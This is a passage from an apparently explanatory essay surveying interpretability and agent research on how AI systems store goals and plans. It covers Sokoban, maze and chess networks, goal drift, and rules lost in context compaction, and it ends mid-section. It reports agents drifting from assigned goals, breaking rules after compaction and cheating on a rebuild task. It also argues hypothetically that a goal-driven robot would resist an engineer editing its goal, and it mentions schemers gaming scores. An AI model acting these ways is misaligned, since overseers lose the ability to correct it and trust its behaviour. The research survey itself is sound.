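Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC. They trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The answers depended on the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could label the training examples only after each level had ended.

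For each square, the probe read only that square's 32 activations in one layer and chose among five answers, so it had just 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board, and letting them read the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly improved them. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network abandoned a path that didn't work or reassigned a box to another target.

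When the agent stands still for five moves, the network gets 15 extra ticks, and over those ticks the decoded arrows steadily became a better match for what the agent later did. A plan could become more settled in this sense without getting better. But among networks saved at different points in training, those whose plans were easier to decode also tended to solve more additional levels when given extra ticks.

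To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent took when left alone, and a long one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The change counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size using random weights. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels of each type.

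| Layer changed | Agent's own route, probe weights | Agent's own route, random weights | Route of a box, probe weights | Route of a box, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random weights varied widely between sets, but the trained probes were clearly better overall. This is good evidence that the agent represents a plan that guides its behaviour, but not that it has a replaceable goal, because it was still putting the same boxes on the same targets. The change counted as a success only if the agent took the long route, so the experiment tested only whether the researchers could choose how the agent reached its goal.

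### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a DRC constructs such plans. The network has 96 *channels*, each holding one number per square. They labelled 59 of them *path channels* because these encode future movements directly. For example, a high value on a square in a "push right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square. Researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe.

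The network builds a route from both ends. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets by activating path channels nearby. Others extend the path, mostly by copying a value such as "push right" to the next square along, while weaker kernels add turns. A ten-push path that grows by one square per round at each end takes about five rounds instead of ten. Walls produce negative values, which stop the path. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

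The negative values also let the network back out of dead ends. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the kernels for straight paths are stronger than those for turns, until it hit a wall. A negative value then spread back along the path and weakened it, and the network extended the path in the other direction from the junction, which produced a working route. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a path through the wall.

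The plan also persists from move to move. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one channel holds the earlier push while another stores the later one until it is needed. To measure how much the agent depends on this stored plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute it from the current picture. The agent's success rate on medium levels fell by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10 per cent, and to a random 37 of the path channels, by 41 per cent.

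So this network relies heavily on its stored plan. That doesn't prove that every Sokoban player needs one, because a network trained with memory will do badly when it suddenly loses that memory. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network that had no memory and did all its computation in a single pass.

The same researchers tried to change the agent's next move by altering different channels. They succeeded 86 per cent of the time with the channels for box movements and 53 per cent with those for the agent's own movements. When they used probes instead, the rates were 83 and 21 per cent. They conclude that the probes had partly learned from channels that merely correlate with the plan, like the blue boxes in the courier example. The highest success rate, 99.7 per cent, came from channels that encode only the next move. A high success rate is therefore not enough to identify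 a goal, since these channels specify nothing beyond a single step.

### A plan without a separate goal

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for plans that score well on an internal objective. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides for a 2026 conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a "concrete example" of one. The network has 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model.

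The researchers make a strong case that the network searches. It builds alternative routes, discards those that hit walls and chooses among the rest. Its kernels also encode which square a push leads to, which is part of a world model. The researchers found these features in four other networks that they trained separately.

The case for an internal objective is weaker. The researchers' candidate is the strength of the values along a path, which determines the path the network takes. The slides describe this as "sort of a value function". It differs from the training reward, which falls by 0.1 with every step, whereas the values don't get weaker on longer paths. The network usually takes the shorter path only because it is completed sooner. The researchers used this quirk to make the agent take the longer of two paths. But these values only rate paths, and don't specify what the paths are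 for.

The locations of the targets specify an outcome, and some channels represent them, but the network can read them from the picture at every step. The rule that boxes belong on targets is built into the kernels that start a path at every target, just as the aim of copying was built into Chapman's block-stacking program.

An engineer could test this by making the network register a target on an empty square. The agent would presumably push a box there, so the target would be replaceable in a narrow sense. But no obvious variable would make the agent walk to a chosen square and leave the boxes alone. On the evidence so far, the network represents targets and stores a plan for one built-in task. Whether that makes it a mesa-optimizer depends on how separate an objective has to be to count as explicitly represented.

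### A maze network with a movable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They found a target inside the network that they could partly move, although nobody has shown that the network plans. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

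In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, the researchers could predict its choice 82 per cent of the time from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes divide. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. They describe the network as having several goals that depend on the context.

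About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each with a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that show where the cheese is. They copied the activations in these channels from one maze into another. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision point in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though other information in them has some influence.

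Setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen position could also redirect the mouse. The mouse often walked through the maze to roughly that position and ignored the real cheese. It used its existing ability to get around walls, so the change did more than force a turn. But the method worked poorly for places far from the usual route to the top right.

Mini and colleagues measured how well the edits worked by calculating a typical probability per move along the direct path to a square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per move, the mouse has a less than 3 per cent chance of completing a ten-move path without deviating, although it may still reach the square after wandering. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways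 the researchers hadn't found.

Some of their other edits worked in only one direction. They recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that change from the activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it didn't make the mouse more likely to. If these edits were adjusting the strength of a goal, both should have had an effect.

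These edits may also leave the mouse's goal unchanged. The activations encode where the cheese is, and a mouse that goes to the wrong place because it is misinformed about the cheese still has the same goal. Mini and colleagues note that subtracting the cheese difference often has the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving cheese. The single bit in the loading cart was similarly ambiguous, since it could stand for a fact or a goal. An engineer would have to change something else to make the mouse avoid cheese or look for something it never encountered in training.

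### Retargeting the search

In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed that engineers might align an advanced AI system with their aims by "retargeting the search". If training produced a system with a general procedure for finding ways to achieve any target it was given, engineers would locate where the system stores its target and work out how it represents the outcome they want. They would then replace the stored target with that representation. This would let them use the system's existing search ability without having to train it to have the right goal.

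Under the proposal, a system must have a search procedure that works for many targets, a target that is separate from the procedure, and an internal description of the desired outcome, and the search must control what the system does. The Sokoban network searches, but only for ways to put boxes on targets. The maze network has a movable target but no known search procedure.

A preliminary experiment in 2025 looked for the whole combination in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights that takes in a sequence of recent observations. It earns rewards for a variety of achievements, many of which depend on others. To make a pickaxe, for example, it needs a crafting table, which requires wood. A single stored target that could change from wood to the table to the pickaxe would be useful here.

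The researcher trained linear probes to predict which achievement the agent would complete next, what it would gather or craft, and which square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were just as accurate. A player who has wood and is standing beside a crafting table will probably craft something, so the observation alone is often enough to make the prediction. Using the probes' weights to change the agent's activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

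Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researcher made copies of the agent and trained each one further with a reward for only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, while penalising large changes to the weights. The researcher then put the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of them, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, were enough to make the original do as well at the new task as the copy. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which are similar tasks, overlapped a good deal. When the researcher inserted two sets at once, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

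The researcher thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which an engineer can strengthen or weaken, but no long-range reasoning that can be redirected to a new goal. This is reasonable, though linear probes would miss a goal that the network represents nonlinearly. The transplants also fall well short of Wentworth's proposal. Each new goal required another 50 million steps of training to find which weights to change, whereas a courier with a replaceable address needs only seven new bits. It isn't clear that the method would work for a goal unlike anything in the agent's original training.

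### Look-ahead that the output ignores

Chess networks are useful for testing whether an internal search controls what a system does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines the network with an external search, but the network plays well by itself. The network chooses a move from one position in a single pass, with no memory of earlier positions. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a word in a text, so researchers can examine the activations for each square separately.

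The researchers wanted positions that call for looking ahead, so they started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has a single best line of play. The researchers count the opponent's moves too, so the "third move" is the player's second move, made after the opponent's reply.

For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing one piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move would land typically reduced the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the first move's landing square and the square they had altered, the most influential other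 square lowered it only to about 37 per cent on average. Leela's choice of first move therefore depended unusually heavily on the square where the third move would land.

They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the probability from 50 to 18 per cent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

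These results apply to puzzles the network solves, most of which involve sacrifices, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, in ways that vary greatly with the position.

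Leela therefore represents a plan but doesn't store it. It works out its line of moves again from each new position, whereas the Sokoban network does much worse if it loses the plan it has built up. Winning is the aim in all the chess puzzles, so the experiments don't show whether anyone could replace that aim with another.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can also work out the right line and then play a different move. They developed a way to read which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but did not choose it in the final output. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They included only puzzles in which the network,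 given the first move of the winning line, would find the rest.

The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could still decode the future moves, and interfering with the network's representations of those moves still lowered the probability of the correct first move, though by less than before. Another part of the network estimates who will win, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

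Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the calculation. The right answer involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed its activations away from concepts such as king safety, it solved 72 per cent of these puzzles. Making the network more aggressive in general would help with puzzles like these whatever had caused the mistakes, so this result alone doesn't prove their explanation. But the finding that the network computes the right line without playing it doesn't depend on that explanation.

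This is a problem for retargeting the search, because an engineer could put the right target into a working search procedure and other parts of the network could still determine the action. It also shows that information can influence a network's choice without determining it, so evidence that a plan has a causal effect isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

### Targets and plans inside language models

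Looking for goals is harder in language models, which are much larger and do many different tasks. Besides running maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues tried to decode what GPT-OSS-20B represented about the maze. They trained probes to identify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, using activations from just before the model began to write its reasoning.

A probe with an extra layer was correct about 70 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the maze. A linear probe was correct only 39 per cent of the time in 11-by-11 mazes. The better probe nearly always marked the goal's true location, but it also marked several nearby squares. When it was limited to one square, its prediction was less than two steps from the goal on average. The model therefore seems to represent the goal's location roughly.

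The researchers then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, and on average 83 per cent were. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that some mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But 87 per cent of the moves were optimal in the real maze, so the decoded map matched the model's behaviour less well than the real maze did. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible locations for the agent and the goal, but this is weak evidence because allowing more locations also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

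The evidence for a represented plan is weaker. Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves together. It used activations taken before the reasoning, and got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing among four directions would get five right about 0.1 per cent of the time. But a guesser who knew only that the goal was up and to the right would usually have two sensible directions, and would get five right about 3 per cent of the time. Much of the probe's success could therefore come from rough information about the goal's location.

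After the model wrote out its reasoning, the same probe predicted the first move 66.5 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model's activations encode less about the layout of the maze and more about the next action. A simpler possibility is that the written reasoning often states the next move, so the model only has to copy it.

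They also tried to change the target by moving the goal or the agent to another square and copying the resulting activations into the original run, mostly without success. The probes had read the map, including the target, at certain kinds of position, but copying a single layer's activations there had no effect on the model's moves. Copying worked only when they did it in all the layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or at the last position before the move. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the maze is close to giving the model a different maze.

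Other work offers better evidence that language models prepare for later words. Arghal and colleagues cite several papers, including one from Anthropic, as showing that models can select a later output before they write the words leading up to it. In Anthropic's best-known example, the later word is the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. A rhyme chosen in advance is a represented target that the words before it have to lead to, but it lasts only for a line. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's explanations hold for the particular prompts it studied, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

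A target for one line of verse is also very different from a goal that guides a model through hundreds of actions. In the maze experiments, the goal was available in the prompt before every move, so someone could have redirected the model to another square by editing the text.

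## Language agents that keep their goals in text

Most *language agents* keep their goals in text. In a language agent, ordinary software called a *scaffold* connects a language model to tools such as a web browser or a file editor. The scaffold gives the model an instruction, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so any task-specific information has to come from the text.

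### How text carries a goal between passes

The text a model receives is its *context*, and the most it can receive at once is its *context window*. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) writes the history at step t as:

Hₜ = [s, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁]

Each u is a message to the model, each a is its response, and s is the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that often contains the goal. New messages go at the end while s stays at the front, so a goal in s is part of the input on every pass.

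The model doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every token. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the software can keep them in a *cache*. With 50,000 tokens of context, the next pass computes activations for one new position instead of 50,000. But the computation for that position still has to combine the cached activations for the instruction with those for everything that has happened since. The model could recompute the cache from the text, so if an engineer deleted it, the agent would take longer over its next action but otherwise behave the same.

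Agents can also write plans, task lists and notes to files. A file lasts longer than the context, but it affects the model only when the agent or the scaffold copies it back into the context.

*Position* (2025), a paper about language model agents, stresses that the model is stateless, so an agent's apparent persistence depends on how the text in its context is selected, summarised and added to. This fits the view that a goal is one more state variable. The context is the memory m in π(a | o, m), and the scaffold helps to update it. But a goal in a system prompt also looks like a stored goal, since it specifies an outcome, lasts from one decision to the next and is easy to edit. To count as one, it must also pass the intervention test, which it sometimes fails in experiments with simulated stock trading.

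### Goal drift

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it by having four models manage an investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. The agent then received emails and news articles that encouraged the other goal but never directly told it to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent whose share fell from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2.

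When the system prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one, and that it should ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every model. The goal stayed in the context with both versions of the prompt, so loss of access to it can't explain the drift.

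In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue the other goal as a means to its main one, then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 trading quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their own history. However, an agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools,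 which raises its drift score even though it hasn't moved towards another goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a version with a temporary goal that lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others identified the right goal and spent new money on the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held.

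Some of this apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently when the system prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already owned, but not when the prompt left this out.

The same researchers also ran something close to an intervention test. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to make emissions the goal and let the agent continue for ten more. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched. For the models that failed to switch, editing the system prompt was not enough, because the context still contained 15 steps of actions towards the old goal, which were in effect a second record of it.

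How much the history matters also depends on the task. When the models had to put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, most recovered fully after taking over from an agent that had drifted. In programming tasks, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that drift was much more likely in one direction than the other. The paper identified accumulated context as one likely factor, along with the model's values and pressure to abandon the constraint.

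*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in both invented and more realistic conversations, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Suppose each turn adds 0.1 to an agent's drift and corrects 20 per cent of what has built up. Drift would then settle at 0.5, where the two amounts are equal. If reminders doubled the rate of correction, it would settle at 0.25.

### When the plan is in plain view

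History can also interfere with a task that has no competing goals. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan, so the model only had to work out the next sum.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about:

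H = ln s / ln p

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.999, that rises to 693 steps. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but when it had to answer without reasoning beforehand, its chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 turns. Its accuracy must have dropped as the conversation went on.

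To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of these were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, and versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't show it at all. Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could complete in one turn. In these tests, which predate more capable models, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers when it answered directly, while GPT-5 could add 2,176 with reasoning.

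In these experiments, the model received the complete instruction at the start. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, revealed it in pieces. In one example, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour, but is told only at the end that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before then will say three hours, but the correct answer is five. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the models received the original instruction all at once. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95 per cent of the original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

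The researchers also tried restating the instruction. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the model receives the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
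| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

A full restatement at the end recovered about half the loss, though it also gave the model another attempt. Even then, scores were 14 to 18 points lower than when the model received the same pieces in a single message with no conversation before it. The models seem to have relied too heavily on their own earlier answers, which were based on guesses about missing details. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

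### What compression removes

A long enough task fills the context window. Most scaffolds then use *compaction*, in which a model summarizes the work so far, the scaffold discards the old context, and the agent continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats the shortened context, together with the model's next response, as the agent's new internal state. Anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model unless the agent can find it elsewhere.

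*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of an assistant clearing out an inbox. The summary of its context describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails but leaves out the user's restriction, so the assistant keeps a goal without the condition that limited it.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens when rules of this kind disappear from an agent's context. Seven models never broke the rules while they were visible, but broke them 30 per cent of the time after compaction replaced the context with a summary. The rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38 per cent when it didn't. Copying the rule unchanged into the new context brought violations back to zero and added only about 47 tokens. This is unusually direct evidence that keeping an instruction in the text affects behaviour.

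The agents still complied in most cases without the rule. The effect of compaction was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for general safety norms, presumably because training had already built many of the norms into the weights. A rule specific to one deployment may exist only in the context.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer tasks. In one, agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, without using the internet and without basing their version on the original. On average, the first summary left out nearly one of these three rules and the tenth left out nearly two, although the summary prompt explicitly requested constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Cheating began before the first summary, so the missing rules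 can't explain why it started.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same regardless of how often compaction occurred. Salle and colleagues think this is because the agents could recover most of what they needed from their work, which remained in files. They found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. The summaries omitted 6 per cent of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The study didn't measure how often the agent then failed to follow the missing instructions.

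A courier faces the same problem if the address is printed on the parcel but the customer only asked aloud not to ring the bell. The courier can reread the address after forgetting it, but has to remember the request.

### Storing the goal or plan separately

Storing the goal separately can help if a summary loses part of the instruction. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested this in 12-hour runs. In "goal mode", the agent writes down a goal at the start, keeps it active and marks it complete only after checking the result. This raised GPT-5.4's average score from 26.1 to 31.8, but GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1. The "Ralph loop", a script that restarts the agent with the same prompt each time it stops, raised the scores from the same baselines to 27.6 and 43.4. Goal mode therefore helped GPT-5.4 more than the Ralph loop did, but made no clear difference to GPT-5.5. Some of GPT-5.4's results come from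 a single run, and both methods also stop the agent from giving up early, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of storing the goal.

Tracking progress may matter more than storing the goal. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), agents scanned code repositories for a required number of items. Many standard agents could find ten but failed every time they needed 50 or 100, because they submitted duplicates or stopped too soon. An external controller that tracked the target and the agent's progress raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 30.6 to 69.4 per cent in one scaffold and from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent in another. GPT-4.1 succeeded 72 per cent of the time with the controller, compared with 44 to 47 per cent with general-purpose memory systems.

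*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) removed an agent's memory of its progress on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Its success rate fell by only 4.48 percentage points, but the average run grew from 14.6 to 20.3 actions. The agent still mostly chose valid actions, but it took longer to move from one stage of a task to the next.

A stored plan by itself may add little. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan during ALFWorld tasks, then compared its activations with and without the plan in its history. The difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means the activations point in the same direction. This doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan, because its later messages may have repeated parts of it. Removing the plan also shortened the history. In an exploratory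 test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

They also compared ways of shortening the history, with 150 runs of each. The agent succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs with its full history and 22.0 per cent when it kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages. Adding the plan to the shortened history gave 20.7 per cent, and adding occasional reminders gave 24.7 per cent, a difference of only six runs. The shortened histories had also lost observations and actions, which a plan written near the start couldn't replace.

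Files can preserve some of what a shortened history loses. In *InfiAgent* (2026), agents covered less of their task and performed less consistently when a compressed history replaced their file records, even with a large context window. A scaffold can also enforce a plan by restricting which tools an agent can use at each step, so that success depends less on the model's attention to the plan. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) compared simulated robots with no stored plan, a temporary plan, a persistent plan, and a persistent plan with this restriction. The restriction was critical for reliable success on long navigation tasks.

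### Agents that reason about their goals

An agent that can read its goal can also think about it. Some people who work on AI safety expect capable agents to do this routinely, because during a long task they have to work out what the instruction means and which subgoals serve it. They worry that an agent might eventually reinterpret its main goal. Its behaviour depends partly on the goal in its context and partly on preferences that training built into its weights, and these may conflict. The agent could spend a long time treating a coding problem as its main goal and then conclude that it has reason to pursue something else. It could write this new interpretation in its notes, and later passes could act on it even if the original instruction stayed the same.

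One objection is that an agent may be able to reason about a goal without being able to change it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers have also used enormous amounts of computation to train models to follow instructions, so an agent may be unable to reason its way out of that tendency. Defenders of the argument reply that an adopted goal can control behaviour while the older drive remains, as when hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on a goal they adopted through reasoning.

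The two sides also disagree about whether to call this a change of goal or the correction of a mistaken belief about what the goal was. A courier, for example, could take a parcel to a different door either because it chose a new address or because it decided it had misread the original one.

The experiments on drift offer only indirect evidence. Menon and colleagues gave agents a system prompt that demanded profit, followed by a user message that demanded lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. The Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they had reliably switched goals when the researchers edited the system prompt. The Gemini models may tend to please the user, or they may have recognised that they were in a test, as some of their transcripts suggest. Models evidently can resolve the same conflict differently, but in this experiment the conflict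 was in the instructions from the start.

Reasoning can also keep an agent working toward its goal, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which adopted the edited goal only in the version that reasons before acting. Researchers could test for reinterpretation more directly by giving agents a clear goal and a long task, with no pressure to abandon the goal. They could compare agents that can write notes about what the goal means with agents that can only reread the original instruction.

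## Whether a stored goal applies in every situation

How long an agent keeps a goal is separate from the goal's *scope*, meaning how much of the agent's behaviour it governs. A medical student may spend ten years trying to become a surgeon without this affecting how she plays tennis. A courier robot that remembers an address until delivery may never consult it when deciding where to recharge. A chess player's aim of winning lasts for only one game, but it governs nearly every move.

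Whether a goal applies in every situation also depends on the goal's form. *On Goal-Models*, an online essay, contrasts utility functions, which measure success in every possible state of the world, with detailed pictures of how someone wants the world to be. An architect with a cathedral in mind can tell whether a change to the plans brings the building closer to what she wants, but her picture may not help her compare two worlds without cathedrals.

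### The fixed-goal assumption

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that the AI has a goal that applies in every situation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist challenged this assumption in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022). A *wrapper-mind* has one terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. The goal is built into the agent's structure, so nothing the agent learns or thinks will change it. The agent's outermost process, the "wrapper", pursues this goal and decides which of the agent's abilities to use and when.

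nostalgebraist objects that capable minds don't seem to need a wrapper. The general capacity for instrumental reasoning that Carlsmith describes can serve one aim after another without a fixed goal in charge of it.

One argument for expecting fixed goals is that agents would protect them. Suppose a courier robot cares only about getting parcels to house A and expects to deliver 90 per cent of them. If an engineer changes its goal to house B, hardly any parcels will reach A. That outcome is much worse by the robot's current goal, so the robot has a reason to stop her. nostalgebraist points out that this argument explains why an agent would keep a fixed goal once it had one, but not how it would get one.

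The argument also assumes that a stored goal applies in a wide range of situations. A robot that consults its stored address only when choosing which way to turn won't consult it when an engineer opens its software. To resist the engineer, the robot would have to use the goal to decide whether anyone should edit it.

### Pressure towards a single goal

The best explanation of how a fixed goal might arise relies on variety in training. Training corrects an agent when it scores badly, and a habit or local goal that usually earns reward will fail in some environment. Suppose a *proxy*, an outcome that tends to go with reward, matches the reward in 99 per cent of environments. The chance that it matches in all of 100 randomly chosen environments is about 37 per cent, and in all of 1,000 about 0.004 per cent. With enough variety, the argument goes, only an agent that aims at what the reward measures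 will keep scoring well.

The variety of environments also makes it impossible to store a ready-made response for each one, so the agent has to generate new heuristics as it goes. Defenders of the argument say that the process generating these heuristics must direct them towards some outcome, and that training will push it towards whatever the rewarded outcomes have in common. The process would then contain a goal that applies everywhere, and it could override old habits that had stopped working.

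Critics accept that there would be a generator but doubt that it would contain a fixed goal. An agent that has mastered thousands of video games might enter a new one, see armed figures in red and blue that resemble the teams in games it knows, and try shooting at the other team. Winning means something different in each game, and the generator could match kinds of situation to local goals without any general idea of winning. Defenders reply that if the agent picks good goals even in games unlike any it has seen, something inside it must be functioning as a general goal. The critics doubt that any agent could do this without trial and error, since what looks like a shooting game might reward standing still for 30 seconds.

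The critics also point out that an agent's own behaviour affects what training can correct. An agent that was unlucky the first few times it took the left-hand path may avoid it and never find out that the path was better. A high score also doesn't show what an agent is aiming at, because an agent that understood how it was being scored could do well for some other reason, as a schemer would. Variety therefore seems a good reason to expect agents to have general methods for setting goals, but a weaker reason to expect a single terminal goal.

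Evolution selects animals for leaving descendants, but the animals pursue food, rest and mates, depending on the circumstances. An animal whose only goal was to leave descendants would change its behaviour as soon as it learned that it could clone itself, while one that wanted only food and mates would carry on as before.

### An agent that never considers taking the servers

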